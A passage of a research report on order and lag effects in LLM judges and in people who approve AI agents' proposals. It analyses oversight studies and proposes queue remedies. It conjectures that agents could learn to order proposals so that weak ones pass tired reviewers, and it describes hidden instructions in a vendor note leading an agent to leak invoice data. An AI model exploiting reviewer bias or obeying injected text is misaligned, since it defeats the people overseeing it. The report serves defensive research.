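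In their main experiment, judging the same 2,000 items in different random groups of 25 changed 11 to 22 percent of decisions on harm and grading, compared with 4 to 8 percent for trivial edits such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction. For four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new grouping changed 6 to 15 percent. On an easy task, deciding whether a review deserved at least four stars out of five, it changed only 3 to 4 percent, in line with the finding that umpires alternate mostly on borderline pitches. But on harm and grading, decisions changed 6 to 21 percent of the time even for items the model had judged confidently when it saw them alone.

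Xie and Alanwar also cite studies that found opposite effects. In 2024, Nuo Chen and colleagues found contrast effects when models judged the relevance of documents, while Echterhoff and colleagues found that models carried earlier decisions forward. As with people, the direction of the bias does not seem to be the same for all models and tasks.

### Irrelevant numbers are a different test

Many studies of "anchoring" in AI models put an unrelated number in the prompt and ask for a single judgment. This tests whether irrelevant text can change an answer, but it involves no previous decision.

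*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The researchers gave it a shoplifting case, preceded by a line stating the total of two dice, and asked for a sentence of 3 to 9 months. They collected 500 responses for each total. The average sentence was 6.34 months after a total of 2 and 6.81 after a total of 12, a difference of about two weeks. The average fell slightly between totals of 2 and 4. The difference between totals of 3 and 9 was 0.30 months, compared with 2.53 months in an earlier experiment on people with the same two totals.

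Jev was more sensitive to the order of the possible answers. In one task, it had to choose between a program that eliminated a small risk and one that prevented more harm overall. It chose the program that prevented more harm in 99.6 percent of responses with the options in one order and 65.6 percent with the order reversed.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. He told each model, for example, that a roulette wheel had landed on 10 or on 65, then asked what percentage of United Nations countries are African. He calculated the probability that the model gave to every answer from 0 to 100 percent, and compared the average answer after the low number with the average after the high one. The high number usually raised the average, but by amounts that varied widely between models. His significance tests treat the 101 possible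 answers as independent observations, which he acknowledges they are not.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on each question twice, with and without a feature meant to trigger a bias. On judgment questions, which mix anchoring with sunk costs and other biases, the feature shifted answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. In 30 to 66 percent of comparisons between two answers, the models' choice depended on which answer came first. Prompts that warned against bias helped with some biases but lowered accuracy on the judgment questions by 4.4 percent.

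It is unclear whether stronger models are less susceptible to anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites two studies that found less anchoring in models trained to reason step by step. It also cites a study by Lou and Sun in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were prompted to ignore the anchor.

Tests of the gambler's fallacy in models have a similar limit, because a model could reason correctly about coins and slot machines and still alternate between accepting and rejecting proposals, or show the fallacy in gambling but not in reviewing. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a question about the fallacy from Rabin's 2002 paper. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had six models play slot machines, and five of them talked more about winning back losses when they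 could vary their bets.

### Does sequential processing make bias unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim to prove that models which write text from left to right must favor early information, anchor on irrelevant numbers and depend on order. Their proofs concern attention, the weights that set how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. They assume that

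- attention weights are never negative, and at least one is positive;
- no position can draw on a later one;
- the output depends on both the content and the position of words.

The first theorem states that for some text, reversing the order changes the output, which is close to what the third assumption already states. The theorem also does not show which end of the text has more influence, so a model that favored the latest item would satisfy it too. Wu and colleagues rely on a lemma that earlier positions always receive more total attention. This holds if attention is spread evenly, but fails if every later word draws mainly on the second word, which then receives more than the first.

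The second theorem uses only the first two assumptions to conclude that a number placed before a question must influence the answer. A model that attends to the number but always answers "five" meets both assumptions, yet the number does not influence its answer. Wu and colleagues also estimate that the answer carries at least 3.2 nats of information about the number. When the number is either high or low, as in their experiments, the answer can carry at most 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2). They call their figure an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is more than four times this maximum.

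The third theorem concerns one remedy, averaging the model's answers over every possible order of the items. An exact average is impractical because it takes n! runs for n items, or 3.6 million for ten. An approximate average is practical, since averaging over 100 random orders brings the typical error below 5 percentage points by the theorem's worst-case formula. The theorem also does not show that other remedies fail, such as judging one proposal per call, which leaves no order of proposals to average over.

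The experiments support the conclusion that nothing in the design of these models prevents order effects, but they can't show that the effects are inevitable. Wu and colleagues put an irrelevant number in one of eight sentences and tested 12 models, all several generations old. The number's influence faded with position, and an exponential curve fit the decline better than a straight line.

Wu and colleagues then ran two studies on people. In the first, they recruited 312 participants and analysed data from 289, who estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi. A misleading number pulled estimates more strongly when it came before the background information than when it came after. They report a standardized effect of 0.52, inside their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. But their reported averages and standard deviations imply an effect of about 0.79, and their test statistic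 implies about 0.76, both above that range.

The prediction also relies on earlier research on human anchoring. The part derived from language models contributes a factor of about 0.05, and Wu and colleagues used that research to set the constant, between 7 and 11, that multiplies this factor to reach the predicted range. In the second study, which analysed data from 175 people, remembering six digits instead of two strengthened the effect of position. This is evidence about human memory, and neither study tested whether one decision influences the next.

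### One proposal per call

If the developer makes a separate call for each proposal and passes nothing between calls, there can be no lag effect. Xie and Alanwar recommend separate calls for ambiguous items. They also tested weaker remedies, which left much of the problem in place. They had models judge each group of 25 items in nine orders and took the majority verdict, but 52 to 60 percent of the changes in verdict between groupings remained, partly because reordering a group does not change which items are in it. Majorities over 15 random groupings still differed from the verdicts on single items in 8 to 18 percent of cases. Smaller groups helped little, since 9 to 16 percent of decisions already differed with five items per prompt.

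Shuffling and averaging can also mislead in comparisons between groups. Li and Ding simulated two groups of proposals with the same average quality, but quality varied more in one group. With 150 prompts, the more varied group appeared better on average acceptance rate in 98 percent of simulations. This is an error if quality means the proposal's term in their regression, but not if the question is which group the model accepts more often.

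Separate calls cost less than they seem to, because many providers charge a tenth of the normal price or less for instructions the model has already processed. Suppose the instructions take 5,000 tokens and each proposal another 5,000. By Xie and Alanwar's formula, which ignores the cost of the output, a proposal judged alone with this discount costs the same as 5,500 full-price tokens, compared with 5,200 in a group of 25 without it. For comments of 50 tokens, the figures are 550 and 250, so grouping saves a much larger share of the cost on short items. The discount requires the instructions to come before the proposal.

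Judging each item in a separate call makes the verdicts independent of one another, but not necessarily more accurate. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, the four larger models were slightly better at separating harmful comments from harmless ones, measured against human labels, when they judged comments in groups. When the majority verdict across 15 groupings differed from the single-item verdict, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of ten combinations of model and task. A model that sees only one proposal also has nothing to compare it with, so its standard must come entirely from the instructions.

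An irrelevant number in the proposal can still affect the verdict. When a model answers several questions about one proposal, its answer to one may also influence its answer to the next. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judging several criteria in one call with judging each separately. The single call was less accurate in seven of eight settings, and it made the smaller of the two models more likely to mark a criterion as met.

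## What the order of AI proposals could do to approvals, and how to arrange the queue

No published study appears to have measured the lag effect among people who approve or reject actions that AI systems propose. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about coding agents, which are programs that edit files and run commands for a developer and ask permission for some of these actions. They write that no earlier study had looked at how developers decide on individual requests. The closest evidence is approval rates, logs of accepted and rejected suggestions, and a few experiments in which people judged a dozen or so proposals in a row.

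### What logs and experiments show

People approve very different shares of proposals depending on what the AI asks for. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93 percent for prompts. Developers accept a smaller share of suggested lines of code. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a deployment at ZoomInfo where developers accepted about a third.

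Logs of code suggestions contain many decisions in sequence, but the suggestions differ in merit. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted a larger share of suggestions over the previous seven days. Lasting differences between lenient and strict developers would produce this pattern even if earlier decisions had no effect on later ones.

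*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 168,000 suggestions that GitHub Copilot, a tool that offers code as people type, made to 535 programmers. In these logs, a programmer rejects a suggestion by continuing to type, so a run of rejections may mean only that she was thinking about something else. In a smaller study of 21 programmers, the researchers predicted acceptance with 62 percent accuracy from the code and the suggestion, and with 84 percent when they also included what the programmer was doing.

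Two experiments recorded sequences of approvals more carefully and adjusted for the order of the actions, but neither reports whether one decision affected the next. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 proposed actions, six harmless and six that broke the user's instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task.

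Anthropic's test comes closest to showing an effect of order. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

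That is a serial position effect, but a lag effect could be part of it. If the testers approved nearly every prompt, as ordinary users do, then someone who had answered 50 prompts had often just approved many in a row. Fatigue would explain the drop, and so would a growing tendency to repeat a yes. The gambler's fallacy and the contrast effect both predict more rejections after a run of approvals, so if either was at work, something stronger outweighed it.

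The comparison has other weaknesses. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, and people who get through 50 prompts in a session may click faster than others throughout. The company also sells the automated reviewer it compared with the testers, and that reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

### How many approvals a lag effect would reverse

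Without a direct measurement, the best we can do is apply estimates from other settings to the approval rates above. The largest estimate for asylum judges is −0.033. By the reversal-rate formula, an effect of that size would reverse about 17 in 1,000 decisions at a 50 percent approval rate and about 3 in 1,000 at 95 percent.

The second figure is probably too high. Chen and colleagues found almost no lag effect among asylum judges who gave the same answer in more than four out of five cases. At a 97 percent approval rate, a lag effect of −0.033 is impossible, because the chance of a yes after a no would have to be 100.2 percent.

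It is more realistic to assume that the previous decision shifts the log-odds of a yes by the same amount whatever the approval rate. A lag effect of −0.033 at a 50 percent approval rate corresponds to a shift of −0.132 in the log-odds. At an approval rate of a, the lag effect is about −0.132 × a × (1 − a), which is −0.006 at 95 percent.

| Approval rate | Reversals per 1,000 if the lag effect stays at −0.033 | Reversals per 1,000 if the shift in log-odds stays the same |
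|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 61% (plans in Claude Code) | 15.7 | 14.9 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 97% (permission prompts in Claude Code) | Impossible | 0.2 |

If people who review AI proposals are at all like asylum judges, the lag effect should matter much more for plans than for routine permission prompts. For routine prompts, it is a minor problem compared with inattention. The testers in Anthropic's study let through 86 percent of the dangerous commands.

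A high overall approval rate can include a small share of proposals that are hard to judge. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 proposals are doubtful, and a reviewer approves half of those and all the rest, for a rate of 97.5 percent. All but one or two of the doubtful proposals will come right after an approval, so a habit of alternating decisions would act like a slightly stricter standard for doubtful proposals in general, and a habit of repeating the last decision like a slightly looser one.

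### Which doubtful proposal benefits

When rejections are more common, which doubtful proposals are approved depends on whether each decision makes the reviewer more or less likely to repeat it on the next proposal. For example, an agent might ask to delete old log files that might still be needed, and the reviewer could reasonably approve or reject the request.

Suppose a reviewer is unsure whether to let an AI delete some log files. If she has just rejected a request to delete a customer database, the gambler's fallacy and the contrast effect both make her more likely to approve. If she has just approved a request to delete temporary files, those two biases make her less likely to approve, but anchoring makes her more likely to, because the two requests are alike.

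The memory model of Bordalo and colleagues combines these cases. If it describes the reviewer, someone who wanted a weak proposal approved would put it after a similar, slightly stronger one or after a terrible one.

Nobody knows whether people who review AI proposals tend to repeat their previous decision or alternate, and field studies of other professions have found both patterns. A safeguard that assumes one pattern could therefore make things worse. For example, sending every rejection that follows an approval to a second reviewer would help if the first reviewer tends to alternate, but it would miss proposals approved only because the reviewer was repeating the previous approval.

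### How AI proposals differ from asylum cases

Consecutive asylum cases are usually unrelated, so any influence of one decision on the next is suspect. AI proposals, however, often come from one agent, form steps in one task, and arrive in an order that the agent partly controls. Each of these can link one decision to the next without the reviewer being biased.

A reviewer who sees many proposals from the same agent should learn how reliable it is. Suppose eight of its first ten proposals turned out well. The record becomes 9 out of 11 (82 percent) if the eleventh turns out well and 8 out of 11 (73 percent) if it turns out badly, so the latest result makes a 9-point difference to a sensible estimate. With n earlier proposals the difference is 1/(n + 1), which is only about 1 point after 100 proposals.

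People may react more strongly than that. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes people as updating their trust in an AI assistant after each case, when they learn whether it was right. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often gave disproportionate weight to the most recent outcome. A reviewer who loses confidence in an agent after one bad proposal, despite a hundred good ones, is right to trust it less but is overreacting.

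This kind of learning requires knowing how proposals turned out. If a reviewer knows only that she approved the last one, her only new evidence about the agent is her impression of that proposal.

A reviewer has a much better reason to look back at earlier steps when they are related to the current one. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent whose user has asked it to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. The request looks harmless on its own, and the reviewer can see that it breaks the user's instruction only by connecting it to the earlier step.

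In the experiment, volunteers approved 55.0 percent of harmful requests when they saw a short description of the pending action, 43.3 percent when they saw its exact details, and 32.5 percent when they also saw the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The log also raised the median decision time from 16.3 to 38.6 seconds.

A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, but a single statement linked the relevant earlier steps to the pending action. This group approved 24.2 percent of harmful requests. The adjusted difference from the plain log was −7.9 points (range −19.7 to +3.8), so it remains uncertain whether linking the steps helps. The group approved 85.8 percent of harmless requests, compared with 91.7 percent for the group that saw the short description.

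Whether a step should be approved thus depends on what came before it. In the invoice example, approving the creation of the file is a reason to refuse to send it, and someone who saw only the record of yeses and noes would mistake that good judgment for alternation.

Rejections also change what an agent proposes next. In Claude Code's automatic mode, an AI model reviews the riskier actions. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. The next proposal is then often a corrected version of the rejected one and is more likely to deserve approval, so even a flawless reviewer's decisions would seem to alternate between no and yes. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to a person, who therefore starts reviewing right after a series of rejections.

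An agent's control over the order of its proposals could also become a risk. The agent decides when to ask and can often choose which of several independent steps to propose first. If developers train agents to win approvals, the agents could learn to use orders in which weak proposals pass more often, without anyone intending it. This is a conjecture that no study cited here tested. An agent would gain more from fatigue than from the lag effect, because Anthropic's testers rejected the dangerous command 12 points less often late in a session than early on.

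### Can an approval rule withstand the order of presentation?

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, use a formal model to study what someone can achieve by controlling the order of options. Each voter ranks the options and has a cut-off below which they are unacceptable. She sees them one at a time, cannot change an earlier answer, and approves an option only if it is acceptable and better than everything she has already seen. The paper calls this anchoring, but in this report's terms it is an extreme contrast effect.

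Suppose five voters consider two projects, a and b, and find both acceptable. Two prefer a and three prefer b. If each voter sees her favorite first, she approves only that one, and b wins three to two. If all five see a first, everyone approves a, and the three who prefer b also approve b. Now a wins five to three, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a voting rule anchor-proof if changing the order of presentation can never change the winners. They prove that the only anchor-proof rules are those that produce the same winners whatever the ballots.

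The proof starts from a rule whose result can depend on the ballots. Under such a rule, there must be some situation in which a single voter's ballot decides the result. Say the outcome when she approves x and y differs from the outcome when she approves x and z. Suppose she likes x best and finds all three acceptable. If she sees y, then x, then z, she approves y and x. If she sees z, then x, then y, she approves z and x. Her preferences are the same in both cases, so the order alone has changed the outcome. The rest of the proof shows that two such ballots with an option in common always exist.

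This result holds with only one biased voter, so it also applies to a single reviewer whose approvals take effect directly. However, the theorem establishes only that order can matter in some situations. For example, if seven of ten voters like x best and no other option is acceptable to more than six, x wins in any order, because in this model a voter always approves her favorite.

How much a planner can exploit the order depends on what she knows. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou count an order as manipulation only if its result is at least as good for the planner as another order's in every situation consistent with her information, and better in some. Under rules that meet two modest conditions about unanimous ballots, a planner who knows nothing about the voters has no such order.

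The planner needs little information to find such an order. If she learns that every voter likes option a best, she can show it first to everyone and make it the only winner, whereas other orders could leave it tied with the rest. An agent that has watched a reviewer's past decisions might know as much about that reviewer. Even an uninformed planner could gamble on putting an option first, since it would get a yes from everyone who finds it acceptable and raise the standard for the others.

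The bias in the model is unrealistically large. In a random order, the second-best acceptable proposal gets a yes only if it comes before the best one, which happens half the time. The third-best must come before the best two, which happens a third of the time. A reviewer with 100 acceptable proposals would approve about five on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 5.2). Users who approve 97 percent of permission prompts are clearly not deciding this way.

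Under these probabilities, random order can still produce the right ranking. If 300 such reviewers each saw the proposals in a separate random order, the best would get 300 approvals, the second-best about 150 and the third-best about 100. If all 300 saw the same order, the first acceptable proposal would get 300 approvals even if it was the worst. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou caution that random order removes the bias only on average, that voters may object that it lacks transparency, and that an institution may need each result to be sound.

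### Arranging the queue

No source cited here tests a remedy for the lag effect on a queue of AI proposals, so the support for each remedy comes from other settings.

**Random order** keeps an agent or a clerk from choosing a proposal's neighbours, and it spreads the advantage or disadvantage of following a particular decision evenly across proposals. It also makes the influence of one decision on the next much easier to measure, though it did not remove that influence among loan officers or pathologists. The shuffle should not guarantee a fixed number of good and bad proposals in each batch, because a reviewer who noticed this could predict the last few. It must also keep the steps within each task in order and shuffle only whole tasks.

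**Separating similar proposals** has the most support from field data. It should help whether reviewers tend to repeat their last decision or reverse it, because when consecutive cases were similar, asylum judges reversed more often and emergency doctors repeated more often. But those judges and doctors met similar cases in sequence by chance, and nobody has rearranged a queue to see whether the effect shrinks. A reviewer who sees two versions of the same change an hour apart may also not notice that they conflict, so proposals that interact belong side by side.

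**A second reviewer** helps more if she sees the proposals in a different order. Suppose two reviewers each have a lag effect of −0.033 on proposals they approve half the time, and a proposal needs a yes from both. If they see the same order and made the same decision on the previous proposal, the next one has a 26.7 percent chance of passing after a rejection and 23.4 percent after an approval, a gap of 3.3 points. If the second reviewer's order is independent, the gap due to the first reviewer's previous decision is 1.65 points.

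Showing the second reviewer the queue in reverse also cancels a steady trend over the session, since the tenth of 100 proposals for one reviewer is the 91st for the other. However, requiring two approvals cuts the approval rate for these proposals from 50 to 25 percent, a far larger change than the order effect it addresses. A second review makes most sense for proposals where a wrong yes would do serious harm. In the interview study, each candidate had two interviewers, but the previous candidate still affected the final decision.

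Fixed criteria should help to the extent that they turn doubtful cases into clear ones, since an umpire's previous call has almost no effect on how they call an obvious pitch. They are not enough on their own, because umpires have a written strike zone and still tend to alternate between balls and strikes.

Claude Code's automated reviewer checks each action against fixed criteria, starting with a list of blocked actions, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's early tests, it blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped.

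In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. As with anchoring, one approval made the next more likely, but this differs from a lag effect because the earlier approval came from the user, not the reviewer. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

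People can also set rules before they see any proposal, so that no previous decision can affect the answer. In Yan's experiment, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put most decisions back in the queue. They then approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching actions that reached them, while people who judged every action approved 40.3 percent. The rules did not provide better protection, but they may not have caused the higher approval rate, because the groups also differed in other ways and the first group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask".

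**Paying for accuracy** reduced the lag effect among loan officers in the only randomized test of any remedy covered here. An employer can pay reviewers of AI proposals for accuracy only if some proposals have known answers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends adding incorrect but harmless test proposals to the queue to see whether reviewers notice them, and blocking these proposals before they take effect. It also recommends tracking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. Placing the tests at random would keep reviewers from learning when to expect one.

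**Asking for fewer decisions** gives order fewer chances to affect the answers and also addresses fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had turned on a mode that approves everything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes an alternative in which the user makes one decision about a plan instead of answering a prompt at each step. Each decision about a plan carries a higher risk of reversal, because people reject many more plans than prompts, but people also give it more thought.

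If the reviewer is an AI model, the simplest remedy is to have it judge each unrelated proposal in a fresh context. Related steps need to share a context, because a model that cannot see the earlier steps cannot detect the problem in the invoice example.

### Correcting decisions afterwards

Statistical correction is meant to remove the influence of order from decisions that reviewers have already made. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, consider an evaluator who scores candidates one by one and cannot revise a score. They model how order affects the scores and propose an algorithm that estimates the correct ranking as the scores come in. They prove that no method can do better under their model. In simulations and on scores from online workers, the algorithm often produced better rankings than the raw scores.

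Their method applies to scores, and a yes or no contains much less information. Suppose a reviewer has a lag effect of −0.033 and an approval rate of 50 percent. She rejects 51.65 percent of the proposals that follow an approval, instead of the 50 percent she would reject without the lag effect. So about one in 31 of these rejections is due to the lag effect, but the record doesn't show which one. Someone would have to review all 31 again to correct it.

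If the reviewer also records a score or her confidence, a second reviewer can check only the rejections that were close to the approval threshold. A correction like Wang and Pananjady's could also help reviewers who give scores, but only if its model fits how they judge, which is untested for AI proposals.

### How many decisions it takes to detect a lag effect

Before choosing a remedy, an organisation may want to check whether its reviewers show a lag effect. With n decisions in random order and no other complications, the standard error of the estimated lag effect b is about 1/√n. The approval rate does not change this, because as it approaches 100 percent, the variation in the current decision and the variation in the previous one shrink together.

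By the usual convention, researchers accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The true lag effect then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero, which gives

n = (2.8 / b)², or about 7.85 / b²

| True lag effect | Decisions needed | Comparable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | 140 | Claude Haiku 4.5 on a borderline proposal among 30 in one prompt |
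| −0.08 | 1,200 | Loan officers under flat pay |
| −0.033 | 7,200 | Asylum judges, same day and same type of case |
| −0.015 | 35,000 | Umpires, uninterrupted calls |
| −0.006 | 200,000 | The asylum estimate carried over to a 95 percent approval rate |

The existing experiments on AI approvals are too small to detect effects like those found in court. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study made 880 decisions that followed another decision, enough to detect a lag effect of about 9 percentage points. The 34 people in Yan's study who judged every action made 578, enough to detect about 12 points. Each volunteer in Hossain and colleagues' study also judged six harmful and six harmless requests, so if the order was random, someone who never erred would appear to have a lag effect of −1/11, or −9 points, unless the analysis controlled for whether each request was harmful.

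Detecting an effect takes fewer decisions when there are good measures of each proposal's merit. If the features of each proposal explain half the variation in decisions, 3,600 decisions are enough to detect an effect of −0.033. Differences in leniency between reviewers, drifting standards and related proposals all raise the number needed or bias the result. An organisation therefore has to log the order in which each reviewer actually saw the proposals, which agent made each one, and which ones belonged to the same task.

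When reviewers approve nearly everything, ordinary logs contain very few decisions that follow a rejection. An organisation could get around this by placing obviously harmful or obviously harmless test proposals in the queue at random and comparing the decisions that come next. At a 97 percent approval rate, each of those decisions would provide almost nine times as much information as one from an ordinary log. The tests would also separate the effect of the previous decision from fatigue, because harmful and harmless tests would appear equally often at every point in the session. But the ninefold figure assumes that reviewers reject all the harmful tests. If they reject only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, the comparison needs about 54 times as many decisions as it would if they rejected them all.
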